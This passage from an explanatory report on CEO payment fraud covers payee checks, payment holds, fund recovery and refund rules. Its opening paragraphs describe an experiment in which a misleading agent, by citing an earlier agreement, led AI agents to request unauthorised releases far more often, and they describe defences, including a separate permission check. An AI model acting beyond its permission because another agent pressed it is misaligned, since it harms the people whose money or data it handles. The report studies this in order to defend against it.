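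Appealing to an earlier agreement did increase unauthorised requests. In this test, the agent had first agreed to prepare a brief and to mark claims as verified only when it had evidence. The misleading agent then asked for the release, and in half of the cases cited that agreement as a reason. Unauthorised requests rose from 26 of 60 (43.3%) without the appeal to 58 of 60 (96.7%) with it, and the appeal did not make the agent more careful in any matched pair. The agents' briefs were still factually correct, so an agent can check the facts well but fail to check whether it has permission.

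Some of the jump may come from removing a useful reminder. In an example from Boots, the comparison message asked the agent to review the proposal "on its merits", and the appeal replaced that sentence. Agents with no earlier conversation requested the release in all 60 cases, so 43.3% is the unusual figure. The agreement, the reminder or both may have restrained the agents, and the appeal then removed most of that restraint.

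For payments, the closest equivalent of an earlier agreement is the first person's approval. A message such as "you cleared the first instalment last week, and accounts has signed this one off" is no evidence that the order is genuine. The Pathé fraudsters also took the money in instalments, so they could cite earlier payments when requesting later ones. If a clerk approves 10% of forged orders and an agent behaves as these did, adding the agent would reduce the share approved to 4.3% without such a message, but only to 9.7% with one. These percentages only illustrate the problem, because requesting a publication differs from approving a transfer and larger models may do better.

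A second copy of the same model is an even poorer choice. Boots ran the model with its randomness turned off, so two copies given the same input should give the same answer. The second copy would then pass everything the first one passes and add no protection. Different models might make different mistakes, but a company would have to measure that. The relevant figure is the share of forged orders the agent catches among those its clerks have already passed. Its accuracy on forgeries in general could be much higher, because many of those are easy to detect.

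In Boots's tests of defences, unauthorised requests rose from 47.5% to 76.25% when the agents could see the origins of each report. They fell to 15% when the agents were also told to check the evidence and the limits of their permission, and given the results of trusted checks on the evidence. The agents still completed all 80 legitimate tasks in that condition. Boots changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which helped.

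The remaining 15% never led to a release, because a separate program compared each request with the permissions on record and blocked those that didn't match. That program couldn't read the misleading messages, so their wording couldn't influence it. A payment system can work the same way by refusing any transfer to a new account until someone has recorded a callback. An agent can still be useful before such a block, especially if it looks up the supplier's records itself and sees the clerk's approval and the original email only after reaching a decision.

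The block checks only what the company has recorded. If a deceived clerk calls the criminal's number and records that call as the callback, the program will release the money.

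## What can banks stop or recover after the order is given?

Suppose the clerk believes the finance director, his approver believes the clerk, and the company is ready to send the £180,000. The money still has to pass through at least two banks, and each has a chance to stop it.

| Stage | Who can intervene | When the chance ends |
|---|---|---|
| Payee check | The clerk, if his bank warns him | When he authorises the payment |
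| Screening | The company's bank | When it releases the payment, often within seconds |
| Hold | The company's bank, and anyone at the company who hears about the payment | When the hold runs out or the clerk talks the bank out of it |
| Arrival | The receiving bank | When the account holder moves the money |
| Onward transfer | Each further bank, if somebody tells it what to look for | When the money becomes cash or cryptocurrency |
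| Recall | All the banks involved, sometimes with police help | When no money is left in an account that a bank can freeze |

### Does the name match the account?

When the clerk sets up a new payment, his British bank runs a payee check, which compares the name he entered with the name on the receiving account.

The payee check works best when the clerk already knows whom he means to pay. If a criminal poses as a regular supplier and sends new bank details, the name on the new account probably won't match the supplier's. In CEO fraud, the criminal supplies both the name and the account number. He can register a company called Harbour Acquisitions, open an account in that name and tell the clerk to pay it. The bank will correctly report a match even if the deal doesn't exist. Il Post reports that Fideuram's chairman received the companies' names and account details by email. If the accounts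 belonged to those companies, a payee check would have raised no alarm.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) describes how criminals responded after the UK's six largest banking groups introduced the check in 2020. They persuaded some victims to ignore a "no match" result and told others that a new "safe" account could not show a match yet. Some criminals obtained a match by using mule accounts, which receive stolen money on a criminal's behalf.

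After British banks introduced the check, losses from different types of fraud moved in different directions. UK Finance reports that between 2020 and 2021, losses to invoice fraud fell by 18%, while losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff rose by 51%, from £90.9 million to £137.3 million. By 2025, both were about 40% below their 2020 levels, but losses to CEO fraud were slightly above their 2020 level. This roughly fits the idea that the check helps most when the payer knows the right name. But the pandemic changed fraud in the same period, banks added other defences, and the CEO fraud figures cover only a few hundred cases a year.

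The clearest effect in the regulator's early data was that scams of the relevant kinds shifted from receiving firms that offered the check to firms that didn't. In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the Payment Systems Regulator ordered about 400 more firms to offer it, starting with a group that would raise coverage from 92% to 99% of transactions on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. The regulator claimed only "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of scams.

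The British check covers domestic payments by companies as well as individuals, but not payments abroad. In the regulator's consultation, one respondent asked for it to cover cross-border payments, and one asked for it to cover bulk payments, in which a company sends many transfers in a single file. Scam payments sent abroad rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025, according to UK Finance. Some criminals may have switched to payments abroad because the check doesn't cover them, although new British refund rules, which also exclude payments abroad, began in the same period.

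Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer the check on every credit transfer in the Single Euro Payments Area. They must run it before the payer can authorise the transfer, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (2024). The Euro Banking Association's *Implementing VOP for bulks* notes that lawmakers designed the rule mainly for consumers but also applied it to businesses, including their bulk payments. Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht point out, however, that payers who are not consumers may waive the check. A French company paying a German account in euros therefore has this protection unless it has waived it, but the rule does not protect its payments to an account in Hong Kong.

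There seem to be no public figures yet on how the EU rule has affected losses. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* repeats a claim by the technology company Tietoevry Banking that payee checks cut fraud of all kinds in the Netherlands by 81%. A name check can't stop somebody from using a stolen card, so it is hard to believe that these checks reduced all fraud by that much.

### Screening and holding a payment

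After the clerk authorises the payment, his bank can compare it with the company's usual payments and with what it knows about the receiving account. If the transfer is instant, the bank has little time to do this. In the EU, instant transfers must be completed within 10 seconds, according to Grabowski.

Banks are good at stopping payments that their customers did not make. In 2025, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal by breaking into customers' online, mobile or telephone banking. If a bank phones a customer about such a payment, the customer will say it is a fraud, but the clerk in our example will say his payment is genuine because he thinks it is. UK Finance says that businesses routinely make large payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot. The clerk sends sums of this size most months.

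British banks have nevertheless tightened their screening. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, collected data from 23 payment firms. (An APP, or authorised push payment, is a transfer that the victim approves.) Most firms reported better monitoring since 2023, and many had added specialist teams, some of which phone customers in risky cases to try to break the criminal's influence over them. One firm introduced holds on risky payments along with several other measures, and said its losses were about 50% below its forecast. This is weak evidence about the effect of holds alone, and the comparison depends on how accurate the forecast was.

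A bank can't hold every payment, because nearly all payments are genuine. Frontier Economics found about £116 of scam payments in every £1 million that people and companies sent over Faster Payments. Suppose a bank held 1% of the money and caught half the scam money this way. Of every £1 million, it would hold £10,000, of which only £58 would be scam payments. Holding only large payments to new payees would be more precise, but it would still catch some genuine payments, such as a deposit on an acquisition.

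A hold should help most against scams that rely on urgency and secrecy, because it gives a colleague time to notice the payment and the real finance director time to return from her trip. It prevents a loss only if someone uses that time to check with the right person. At Principle Solutions, the controller checked with the fake lawyer instead.

### After the money arrives

The receiving bank may know something that the sending bank doesn't, such as whether other victims have paid into the same account. In March 2025, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team got a freeze on the account that had received more than $1.3 million from the Missouri home buyer. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the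 transfer, and the sending bank recalled it.

Victims should immediately ask their bank for a recall and report the fraud to the FBI, which can send its own request to the receiving bank. Attorneys for the home buyers who wired over $449,000 in August 2025 had tried to contact the receiving bank and failed. When the FBI team stepped in, the full amount was still in the account, though a criminal watching the account could have emptied it by then.

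Timing can greatly affect how much money a bank recovers, as the Fideuram case shows. According to Il Post, a bank in China returned €40 million at once, while €36 million is still missing. The returned money probably came from the last transfers, which left on the day a Portuguese bank raised the alarm.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives a "success rate" of 58% for the team's freeze requests. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives the losses behind the domestic cases, so subtraction gives those for the international ones:

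| Destination of the money, 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the US | 3,574 | $833.0m | $507.0m | 61% |
| Accounts abroad | 326 | $331.0m | $172.0m | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,163.9m | $679.0m | 58% |

A company that has just paid a criminal can't assume that it has a 58% chance of getting its money back. The FBI sends a request only if a case meets certain criteria, and there were only 3,900 of these incidents, compared with more than a million complaints that year (Adams and Reese, *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*). The incidents were also unusually large, averaging about $298,000, compared with $123,000 for complaints about business email compromise (BEC). The frozen money would equal only 22% of that year's BEC losses even if all of it had come from BEC, and the team also handled many other frauds. Frozen money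 also hasn't reached the victim yet, and several victims may have claims on it.

The British recovery rate is lower because the data include victims who noticed late. Frontier Economics found that sending firms recovered 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund, and recovered at least some money in 28% of those claims. The British and American rates cover very different sets of cases, so the gap doesn't show that American banks are better at recovering money.

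### Who bears what is left?

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers tricked into sending a domestic transfer, normally within five business days. The receiving bank pays half. Over the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics puts the figure at 65% when it counts all consumer scams over Faster Payments, up from 54% before the rule. Much of the gap between 88% and 65% comes from payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges.

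The scheme covers individuals, microenterprises and small charities. A building supplier that regularly makes £180,000 payments is almost certainly too large to qualify. If it did qualify, its bank would have to refund at most £85,000, so the company could still lose £95,000. Payments abroad don't qualify, even from eligible customers. Banks can also refuse a refund if the customer was not careful enough, although they did so in only about 3% of claims.

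UK Finance's figures cover businesses of every size, and they show how little of the money lost to a fake boss comes back:

| Share of losses returned, UK, 2025 | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal posed as police or bank staff | 80% | 71% |
| Invoice and mandate fraud | 71% | 38% |
| CEO fraud | Under 10% (26 cases) | 23% |

These percentages combine refunds with money that banks recovered from the criminal's account. Businesses got back a fairly large share of their losses when the criminal posed as bank staff, so being a business can't be the whole reason victims of CEO fraud get back a small share. Their payments may be larger or go abroad more often, but the figures don't show this.

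Refunds move the loss from the customer to the banks, but requiring them can also prevent fraud by giving banks more reason to stop scams. Frontier Economics estimates that consumer scams over Faster Payments fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Under the old rules, consumers would have borne £34 million of that amount and banks the rest. More generous refunds also shift £39 million a year in losses from consumers to banks.

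The rule may not explain the whole fall. It applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and payee checks spread to more firms at about the same time. The best evidence that the rule helped comes from differences between firms. Receiving firms had previously owed victims almost nothing. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, but bad luck is unlikely to explain why the worst had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best.

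Scams moving abroad could cancel most of the gain. Frontier Economics estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, after subtracting £44 million to £56 million in extra costs for payment firms. It then adds £18 million for scams that victims have not yet reported and subtracts £39 million in case the rule caused the whole rise in consumer scams abroad, which leaves between −£4 million and £8 million. The £39 million is probably too large, because some of those scams would have happened anyway, but fraud might also have grown without the rule.

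The EU is moving in a similar direction. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* describes a law agreed in late 2025 that would extend payee checks to more transfers, make firms liable for some losses when a check fails, and introduce a refund requirement. The refund requirement may not help victims of a fake boss, because, according to a summary by the company Binar, it applies only when criminals impersonate the payment provider itself. Binar says negotiators dropped a proposal to include other organisations.

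American rules leave more of the loss with companies, as Choice Escrow found. In 2026, Nacha, which writes the rules for the network that carries ordinary US bank transfers, began requiring both sending and receiving banks to monitor for payments obtained under false pretences, such as those ordered by a fake executive. The monitoring could prevent losses, especially if receiving banks get better at spotting mule accounts, but the new rules don't make banks refund victims. They also don't cover wire transfers, which companies often use for the large, urgent payments that a fake chief executive asks for.
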